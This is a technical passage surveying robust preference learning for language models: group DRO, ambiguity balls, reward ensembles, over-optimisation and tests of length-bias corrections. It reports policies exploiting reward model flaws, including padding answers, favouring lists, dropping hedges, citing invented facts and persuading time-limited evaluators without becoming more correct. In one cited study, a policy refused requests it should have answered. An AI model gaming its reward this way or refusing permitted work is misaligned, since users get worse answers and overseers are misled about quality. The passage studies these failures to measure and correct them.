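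Label errors can also make group DRO penalize length when annotators have no length bias. In the earlier example, the longer response is truly better in 60% of pairs, and annotators choose wrongly 20% of the time, regardless of length. About 27% of the pairs where they chose the shorter response are then mislabelled, compared with 14% of the pairs where they chose the longer one. Even a perfect reward has a higher loss in the group with more errors, so group DRO keeps raising that group's weight. If the reward can depend only on which response is better and which is longer, ordinary training gives the better response a lead of 1.39 and correctly ignores length. Group DRO keeps that lead but subtracts about 0.28 from the longer response's reward. This penalty comes entirely from the annotators' mistakes, and collecting several labels per pair would reduce it.

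### Groups of annotators

The groups can also consist of people. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group objective to DPO and to IPO, a variant that replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one. They call the method GRPO, which is also the abbreviation for an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm. Unlike Sagawa and colleagues, they add the group to the prompt, so the model can learn different answers for different groups. This makes sense when the groups are countries or professions, because a developer may know a user's group at deployment.

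Ramesh and colleagues ran their main test on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question, the country's most popular answer was the chosen response and a random other answer was the rejected one. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and averaged the results over five runs. Compared with ordinary IPO, group robust preference optimisation lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-performing country, and narrowed the gap between the best and worst. The second and fifth groups gained the most weight. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, which had two of the three largest samples, so giving more weight to small groups would not have helped them.

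In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, the method also beat weighting by group size, especially when one group's preferences were harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues note that it has no significant advantage when the groups are balanced and their preferences are equally hard to learn, and that it may be too cautious when average performance matters more.

A group can have a high loss because its annotators disagree. If the annotators in one pool choose almost at random, no reward model can get the loss on that pool much below 0.69, the loss of a coin flip. In another pool, careful annotators might allow a loss of 0.35. Group DRO would put nearly all its weight on the first pool, where there is little to learn. One solution is to train a separate model on each pool and subtract its held-out loss from the shared model's loss on that pool before updating the weights. The weights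 would then depend on how much the shared model could still improve on each pool.

### A ball of distributions around the data

A developer who cannot name groups can instead guard against every distribution within some distance $\rho$ of the training distribution $P$:

$$\min_r\ \max_{Q:\ D(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

Researchers call this set an ambiguity set, or a ball of radius $\rho$. The choice of distance $D$ determines which shifts it contains.

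**Total variation** is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. With ten equally weighted pairs and a radius of 0.2, the worst case moves all the weight from the two easiest pairs to the hardest one, whose weight rises from 0.1 to 0.3. A total variation limit of 0.2 suits cases where up to a fifth of the data might be replaced by something much harder.

**Kullback–Leibler divergence**, which also appears in the penalty on policies, penalizes increases in weight more steeply as they grow. If pair $i$ has loss $\ell_i$, its worst-case weight is proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ corresponds to a larger ball. Two pairs with losses of 0.3 and 0.9 get weights of 0.35 and 0.65 when $\tau = 1$, but the second gets more than 99% of the weight when $\tau = 0.1$. These weights can represent changes in how common the existing kinds of pair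 are, but not kinds of pair that the data lacks.

**Wasserstein distance** counts how far the probability has to travel as well as how much of it moves. Pairs can therefore change slightly, as when users reword a prompt or responses get a little longer. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, approximate the worst case by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

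$$\frac1n\sum_i \ell_i + \rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i \|\nabla_{z}\,\ell_i\|^2}$$

Here $z$ is the numerical representation of a pair. The penalty is large if small changes in the pair cause large changes in the loss.

A ball over whole pairs allows the prompts, responses and labels to change together. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that this is needlessly cautious. Developers control how they collect prompts and responses, while the uncertainty about what people prefer remains however much data they collect, so the method guards only against changes in the preferences. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use separate radii for the mix of groups, the prompts and the labels. If up to a share $\rho$ of the labels might flip, the worst-case loss for a pair with margin $m$ is

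$$-\log\sigma(m) + \rho\,\max(m,0)$$

For $\rho$ below one half, this is lowest at $m = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, which is about 2.2 when $\rho = 0.1$. Ordinary training has no such limit, so it keeps widening the margin. The limit prevents overconfidence, but it applies equally whether the margin comes from quality or length.

### Results for reward models and DPO

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, trained reward models with the total variation ball. They calculated the worst-case weights separately for each small batch of training pairs. They started from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained on 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback dataset, and tested on RewardBench. The table gives averages over five runs.

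| Radius | Average | Reasoning | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

The best radius, 0.2, improved the average by 0.6 points, about the size of the standard errors. Reasoning improved by 4.6 points, while difficult chat got worse by 2.5. Doubling the radius to 0.4 lowered the average by almost 12 points. Results at large radii also varied widely between runs. In one run that Mandal and colleagues report in more detail, the model trained at a radius of 1.0 scored above 70% on every reasoning subset, far above the five-run average of 44.7%. At that radius, all the weight in a batch can go to its hardest pair, which may well be mislabelled.

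Robust DPO was more stable. Accuracy on MT-Bench comparisons rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at a radius of 0.4. On HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it rose from 69.2% to 70.6% at 0.8 but dropped to 64.5% at 1.0. Accuracy also rose on held-out pairs from the training dataset, from 60.9% to 64.5% at the largest radius. Those pairs involved no shift, so part of the benefit may come from training more on hard pairs.

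Xu and colleagues tested robust versions of DPO that use Kullback–Leibler and Wasserstein balls. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favoured expressions of fear, then evaluated it as the preferences shifted towards anger. As one would expect, ordinary DPO did best when the preferences stayed close to those in training, and the robust versions did better after larger shifts.

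Their larger experiment is harder to interpret because ordinary DPO seems to have damaged the model. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the Kullback–Leibler version scored up to 75% on a test of instruction following, compared with 62% for ordinary DPO, and up to 24% on hard mathematics, compared with 3%. But when Jian and Yang applied DPO to the same model, using labels from the same reward model but a different training setup, it scored 75.4% and 19.5% on what appear to be the same two tests. Much of the robust version's advantage may therefore have come from avoiding a bad training run.

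The theory also suggests that robust training needs more data. For linear models, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robust weights shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for robust training and four times as much for ordinary DPO. They do not know whether a better analysis would close this gap.

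### Why a ball can miss a length reversal

Suppose people chose the longer response in 60% of training pairs and will choose it in only 40% at deployment. If nothing else changes within the two groups, this moves 20% of the probability, so the shifted distribution lies just inside a total variation ball of radius 0.2. The worst-case loss in that ball is an upper limit on the loss after the reversal, but it can be a very loose one, because the worst distribution in the ball may have little to do with length.

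Consider 100 training pairs:

- In 60 pairs, people correctly chose the longer response, and the loss is 0.3.
- In 30 pairs, people correctly chose the shorter response, and the loss is 0.9.
- The other 10 pairs are mislabelled, five in each length group, and the loss is 3.

With a radius of 0.2, the worst case moves weight from the easiest pairs to the mislabelled ones, whose share rises from 10% to 30%. The correctly labelled pairs in which the shorter response won stay at 30%. Giving named groups equal weight instead raises those pairs to 43% and the mislabelled ones to only 11%. Group DRO can only reweight whole groups, so it cannot single out the errors.

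A larger reversal, from 80% to 20%, needs a radius of 0.6, well beyond the radius at which Mandal and colleagues' reward models deteriorated. Group DRO includes this reversal without needing a radius, because its uncertainty set contains every mixture of the two groups. Sagawa and colleagues describe such a set as wider than a ball but with fewer degrees of freedom. A Wasserstein ball around the prompts and responses provides robustness to small changes in the text, but this doesn't address a length reversal, which can change people's choices without changing any of the texts.

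The groups have to match the shift, though. Jian and Yang automatically clustered preference pairs into six groups by content, then changed the mix of groups at test time. Worst-group accuracy for a small Qwen model was 76.2% with ordinary DPO, 76.8% with group DRO and 78.9% with the Wasserstein version of DPO. For a small Llama model, the figures were 83.4%, 83.4% and 80.9%. Group DRO barely helped, even though the test used the same groups in a different mix. Automatic clusters would be even less likely to help with a shift in length if the longer response won about equally often in each cluster.

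Neither approach covers the unusually long responses that can appear after optimisation, because a mixture of existing groups contains only existing pairs and a Wasserstein ball extends only slightly beyond them.

### Worst-case training of the policy

Worst-case training of a reward model changes its scores, but a developer can also keep the scores and train the policy for the worst case. Mandal and colleagues do this in the second stage of their method, which gives more weight to prompts on which the policy currently earns a low reward. In their tests with PPO, a radius of 0.1 raised accuracy on MT-Bench comparisons from 59.9% to 61.6% and on HHH Alignment from 66.9% to 68.1%. Most larger radii made little difference.

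This kind of robustness concerns the mix of prompts. Like the group-invariant training of Zheng and colleagues, it treats the reward as correct. If the reward model favours padding, the policy can therefore learn to pad its answers to the low-scoring prompts too.

A sufficiently flexible policy would not need this stage, since the best response to a prompt does not depend on how often the prompt occurs. Similarly, Ramesh and colleagues prove that when the prompt includes the group, ordinary training produces the same policy as training for the worst group with the same reward. Any benefit in practice comes from the limits of the model and its training.

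### Taking the worst of several reward models

Reward model ensembles do address errors in the reward. The developer trains several reward models and combines their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a measure of disagreement from the average. In the standard early study, *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from different random starting points and fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, all with nearly the same accuracy on held-out data.

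Although their accuracies were similar, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses in best-of-16 more than half the time. Combining five models helped, particularly when each came from its own pretraining run. On a summarisation task, responses selected by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble raised this to 87.3% when its models shared their pretraining and to 90% when they were pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the results, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. The method of combining the scores mattered little, and a plain average usually did about as well as any other.

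Taking the lowest score also requires the reward models' scores to be comparable. Each model can add a different constant to its scores for each prompt, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that keeps the average of the two rewards in each pair near zero.

An ensemble fails when its members make the same mistake, as this example with three reward models shows.

| | Scores for the concise answer | Scores for the padded answer | Lowest scores |
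|---|---|---|---|
| One model favours padding | 1.2, 1.3, 1.1 | 2.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.1 and 0.4 |
| All three favour padding | 1.2, 1.3, 1.1 | 1.8, 1.6, 1.7 | 1.1 and 1.6 |

Using the lowest score selects the concise answer in the first row and the padded one in the second. The models in the second row hardly disagree, so subtracting a measure of disagreement wouldn't help either.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several shared errors of this kind. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, summaries were twice as long and copied twice as much from the original text. The share of assistant answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half. The equilibrium theory suggests that different random starting points can't prevent these errors, because every model trains on the same pairs. If each model were trained on annotators with a different attitude to length,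 the models would be more likely to disagree about it.

### Regret instead of worst-case reward

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) has a reputation for excessive caution, which Wang, Liu and Blanchet try to avoid in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (May 2026). They assume that the true rewards for a prompt's responses differ from the learned rewards by at most $\delta$ in total. Ordinary DRO selects the policy with the highest worst-case reward. Their method instead selects the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between a policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same true rewards.

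With $\pi_i$ for the probability of response $i$ and $\hat r_i$ for its learned reward, the two objectives are

$$\text{DRO:}\ \ \max_\pi\ \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \delta\max_i \pi_i \qquad\quad \text{Regret:}\ \ \max_\pi\ \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \max_i\big(\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i\big)$$

The DRO penalty depends only on the largest probability, whichever response has it. The regret penalty is large when a response with a high learned reward has a low probability, since the policy would get less reward than possible if that response were really the best.

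Suppose a prompt has two responses with learned rewards of 1.0 and 0.4, and $\delta = 1$. DRO gives each a probability of 50%, which ignores the ranking. The regret method gives the first response 80% and the second 20%. If the learned rewards are right, the average reward is 0.88 instead of 0.70.

Wang and colleagues apply this to language models by adding a bonus to the rewards in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The full version lets $\delta$ grow as the policy moves away from the starting model. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a small reward model and tracked the policy's progress with a larger, held-out reward model. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows the improvement over the starting policy at the peak of the held-out reward, averaged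 over five runs.

| Method | Held-out reward at its peak | Training reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret method, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret method, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, plain average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Ordinary DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Ordinary DRO did worst, which supports the criticism that it is too cautious. Both ensembles also did worse than PPO with a single reward model, a less favourable result than the one from 2023. But switching from worst-case reward to regret was not enough to beat the ordinary algorithms, since the simpler version, which fixes $\delta$ and gives the whole bonus to one sampled response, scored below both GRPO and PPO. A developer would also need a better evaluator to know when to stop training at the peak. The evaluator here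 was another reward model, so exploiting any bias it shared with the training reward would have counted as an improvement.

Wang and colleagues prove that their regret method does at least as well as ordinary DRO for a given prompt if the learned reward ranks the responses correctly, even when the sizes of the rewards are wrong. Length bias can make the ranking wrong. If the response with a learned reward of 1.0 in the example is padded and the other is better, the regret method chooses the padded one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for ordinary DRO. The regret method makes the policy less sensitive to moderate errors in the reward but does not remove the bias, so a developer who knows that the reward model overrates length should correct the reward before using it.

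## Testing a corrected reward model by optimising against it

Developers fit and check a correction on a fixed audit set, then use the corrected reward on different responses. Optimisation favours responses with unusually high rewards, which may be rare in the audit set. Suppose a reward model is badly wrong about the 1% of a policy's responses that it scores highest. Those responses would barely affect an average over the audit set, but best-of-64 would return one of them for 47% of prompts, because the chance that at least one of 64 samples falls in the top 1% is $1-0.99^{64}$.

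Reinforcement learning has the same effect. With the usual penalty on moving away from the starting model, the best policy is

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a response that scores 3 points above another becomes about 400 times more likely relative to it. Optimisation therefore shifts the distribution of responses even if the prompts and users stay the same.

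### Over-optimisation of a fixed reward

Human labels are too expensive for measuring this shift in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They labelled 100,000 pairs with its "gold" scores, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-N, the gold score followed the curve

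$$R = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$.

Random error alone would not explain the fall. Under simple assumptions, if the learned reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, optimising against it would improve the responses less than the learned reward predicted, but it would not make them worse.

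More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which would raise the achievable gain by only about 41%. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimisation risks exploiting errors in the reward for no extra gain.

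In both experiments, the model that labelled the pairs also judged the results. If it favoured length, longer responses counted as better. The experiments therefore measure errors due to limited data and small reward models, but not biases in the labels.

Over-optimisation also occurs in DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits a similar curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not relieve over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

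### What can happen after a correction

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues study what happens when a developer corrects the reward for one feature and then optimises a policy against it. They start from the linear reliance weights $g$, estimated by regression on the audit set. The simplest correction subtracts the estimated contribution of feature $i$:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

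Repeating the regression on the same audit set then gives feature $i$ a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. This happens for any reward model, so the zero weight is not evidence that the correction works.

The policy's responses can change in other ways. If short answers tend to sound more confident because they leave out caveats, a policy that learns to write shorter answers may also produce answers that sound more confident. Lamparth and colleagues therefore compare two policies optimised from the same starting point, one against the original reward and one against the corrected reward. They classify the result by the change in true quality and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed.

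| Change in quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Contaminated success |
| Same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

### Why audit scores cannot separate these outcomes

Their Theorem 3.9 states that no score computed on the audit set can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The proof is an example with three features, which can stand for length, confidence and accuracy. Only accuracy affects quality, but the reward is the sum of all three. The features are uncorrelated in the audit set, and the correction removes length.

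The four cases differ only in how the features go together in the starting policy's responses. If those features follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, optimising a reward with weights $c$ moves their averages to $\Sigma c/\beta$. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by $-\Sigma_{12}/\beta$ and average accuracy by $-\Sigma_{13}/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ and variances of 1, the four starting policies give these results:

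| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit responses, their features and both rewards are the same in every row, so any benchmark gives the same score in all four cases. Even knowing the true quality of every audit response would not help, because the audit set does not show which features occur together in the starting policy's responses.

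The definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests, because it counts any change in another spurious feature, including a welcome one. In the second and third rows of the example, confidence falls even though the reward still favours it. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5, which is closer to what most people would call substitution. A developer should therefore report the direction of each change as well as its size.

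A developer can get around the theorem by drawing the audit set from the starting policy and weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, normalised within each prompt, to estimate what the optimised policy would do. This works only for mild optimisation. If the rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $2\beta$, the weights are so uneven that 1,000 audit responses give about as much information as 18 responses from the optimised policy.

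Audit scores still have some use despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the policy's performance reached 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy is a reasonable way to discard poor reward models, but models with similar accuracy produced quite different policies.

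By Theorem 3.10, measuring quality and the other spurious features on responses from both optimised policies is enough to separate the outcomes. Those quantities define the outcomes, so the theorem is true almost by definition and is useful mainly as a list of what to measure.

### Reward scale and the choice of audit set

A correction can also change how strongly the reward drives the policy. Multiplying every reward by 0.5 leaves all rankings and accuracies unchanged, but has the same effect on the policy as doubling $\beta$. In the three-feature example, removing length lowers the standard deviation of the reward on the audit set from 1.73 to 1.41, which is equivalent to raising $\beta$ by 22%. The policy would then move less in every direction, and a developer could mistake this weaker optimisation for a reduction in bias. Rescaling the corrected reward to match the original reward's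 standard deviation separates the two effects.

The choice of audit set can reverse a correction. In another example, Lamparth and colleagues use a reward that contains length plus length squared, so its slope depends on how long the responses are. An audit set with responses of average length gives an estimated linear reliance of 1.0, while one with responses averaging 1.5 standard deviations shorter gives −1.4. Subtracting the second estimate increases the reward for length. With the same starting policy, the first correction lowers quality by 0.10 and the second raises it by 0.14, because longer responses are better in this example. A correction fitted on short chat replies could have the wrong sign for long reports.

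### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To test for substitution in a language model, the team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. They tried $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8 with four random seeds each, making 12 runs of 600 steps each.

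They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer to a factual question and states how likely that answer is to be right. Square brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Starting model | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
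| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 [0.53, 0.58] | 0.52 [0.47, 0.57] | 0.41 [0.29, 0.52] |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 [0.78, 0.82] | 0.82 [0.80, 0.83] | 0.84 [0.82, 0.85] |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is guessing) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended and MMLU accuracy held steady, but at $\lambda = 8$ the policy answered far fewer TriviaQA questions correctly while stating slightly higher confidence. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed about the same after training, so the penalty caused the change. A test of sycophancy, which measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it, showed no clear trend.

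Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at $\lambda = 8$ as harmful substitution. The damage is clear, but the evidence for their explanation is weaker. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, and 0.15 of that increase came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence.

Their explanation is that reward models score hedged answers lower, as Fein and colleagues found, and that a length penalty further rewards the policy for dropping hedges. However, they did not test whether the reward model scored this policy's more confident responses higher. The penalty may also have damaged the policy's written answers in some other way, which might not show up on MMLU because each answer is a single letter. The wide interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ suggests that the four runs differed considerably.

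Features other than confidence might also change. Miao and colleagues had earlier tested the same form of length penalty with PPO and found that quality still declined late in training. In the examples they examined, the policy had become too cautious and refused requests it should have answered.

Sycophancy is another candidate. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts describing a conflict in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, although this association does not show that it would.

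### Two published corrections under best-of-64

The team also retested two length corrections on the five reward models from the earlier audit. One was the fitted curve from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, and the other was Fein and colleagues' method of removing a length direction. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and the team compared the response that scored highest before each correction with the one that scored highest after it.

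The next table covers 512 general instructions from AlpacaEval. Correlations are between length and reward within each prompt. Length-adjusted win rates compare the responses selected by the corrected and uncorrected rewards, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, fitted curve | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, fitted curve | Win rate, direction removed |
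|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The fitted curve almost eliminated the pooled correlation, but the within-prompt correlation changed sign for three models and became more negative for a fourth. On school mathematics, the within-prompt correlations became positive for all five models and grew in size for the four newer ones. The accuracy of the answers AllenAI-Llama-8B selected fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

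Removing the length direction worked better overall, but the results for AllenAI-Llama-8B show that an audit can be a poor guide to performance under optimisation. In the earlier test with padded mathematics answers, the correction helped this model more than any other. Under best-of-64 on the same kind of problem, its accuracy was 71.5% before the correction and 71.3% after. The policy probably seldom wrote correct answers padded to nearly three times their normal length, so ranking such answers better made little difference. On general instructions, the corrected reward model selected worse responses than the original.

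Most of the changes in win rate are small, and the length adjustment is imperfect. In work by Yuan and colleagues, asking one model for different response lengths made its adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval vary between 23% and 29%. The team also did not measure confidence or sycophancy in the selected responses, so the drops in quality could come from overcorrection or substitution.

### What 30 published corrections measured

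Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to show success by their definition. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these came from the best-of-64 retest above. Twelve reported better quality after optimisation but did not measure enough other features. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of an optimised policy.

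The survey shows that published results often leave out side effects that a developer would want to know about, not that 25 methods failed. A developer may reasonably accept a correction that improves quality and slightly changes some other feature. Crome, for example, improved the adjusted win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%, and its evaluation also measured refusals of harmless requests, which rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points under best-of-N. Few of the other works measured anything comparable.

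Results also changed when other teams repeated a method. ODIN's developers found that its policies did better than ordinary ones at the same response length. When Bu and colleagues tried ODIN on WebGPT, its policy won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 31%. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Bu and colleagues compared policies after the same number of training steps instead of at the same length, but they show why a method needs more than one favourable evaluation.

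### A test protocol

The recommendations in *Reward Bias Substitution*, with some practical additions, lead to the following procedure:

1. **Choose the measurements in advance.** Include length, stated confidence, sycophancy and correctness. Add refusals, formatting and any feature that the audit showed to be correlated with the corrected one.
2. **Choose at least two starting policies from different model families.** One should be the policy intended for deployment. The four-case example shows that the same correction can help one policy and harm another.
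3. **Record the spread of the rewards.** Calculate the standard deviation on a fixed set of responses before and after the correction, and include a comparison with the corrected reward rescaled to its original spread. Some training code also rescales rewards at every step, so record the spread during training too.
4. **Run best-of-N with both rewards.** Sample 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts and score them with the original and corrected rewards. The same samples can supply results for $N = 4$, 16 and 64, which show whether quality starts to fall as selection gets stronger.
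5. **Do a short training run with both rewards.** Use the algorithm and settings planned for deployment, with several random seeds. Best-of-N can select only from what the starting policy already writes, while reinforcement learning can make new kinds of response common.
6. **Compare the resulting responses.** Report the change in quality and in every measured feature, with confidence intervals, separately for each starting policy and main type of prompt.
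7. **If quality does not improve, try weaker corrections.** Subtract a quarter, half and three-quarters of the estimated contribution. If one of these improves quality, the full correction was too strong.

The last step cannot always identify the cause of a failure. If no weaker correction helps, the feature may have carried useful information. But in the overcorrection row of the four-case example, length has no effect on quality, and every partial correction still lowers quality because longer responses happen to be more accurate.

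When a developer tests many features, some will appear to change by chance. With five independent features tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a substitution. The developer can check any surprising change with a second set of runs before rejecting the correction.

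Best-of-N takes fairly little compute because both rewards can be applied to the same samples. Training takes more, since two starting policies, two rewards and four seeds require 16 runs, and testing rescaled or weaker corrections adds to that. A developer with a large policy could screen corrections with best-of-N and train only on the most promising one. Using a smaller policy instead would save compute, but the features might be correlated differently in its responses.

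### What the test can miss

A good result shows only that the measured features did not get worse. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that the reward model from the GRPO experiment was biased towards redundant spacing and invented facts. Of the 17 attributes they tested, ten raised the reward although a strong language model judged them undesirable. Measurements of length, confidence and sycophancy could miss many of these. Automated searches like theirs can find more features to measure, and reading a sample of the highest-scoring responses may reveal others.

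Averages can also hide changes. If a policy becomes more confident on medical questions and less confident on cooking questions, its average confidence may stay the same. Reporting results by type of prompt helps only if the types separate the questions where confidence rose from those where it fell.

A partially informative feature is also hard to classify. The definition of substitution covers only changes in features that have no bearing on quality, so a shift towards another partially informative feature would not count, even if the policy used that feature where it did not improve the response. Developers should report such changes anyway and have people judge a sample of the responses.

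The greatest difficulty is finding a trustworthy measure of quality. If the GRPO team had tested accuracy only on MMLU, the policy with the strongest penalty would have looked slightly better than the starting model. Using another reward model or a language model as the judge is risky if it shares the biases of the reward model being optimised. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy against a checklist scored by a weak language model. During training, the share of newly credited items that stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

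Human evaluators can also be misled. In another cited experiment, RLHF made a model better at persuading evaluators with limited time, but the correctness of its answers barely changed. For tasks without an answer key, a developer therefore needs evaluators with the time and expertise to check the claims in a response. Even a few hundred responses checked this way can be more useful than thousands of quick preferences, which may contain the same bias the correction was meant to remove.
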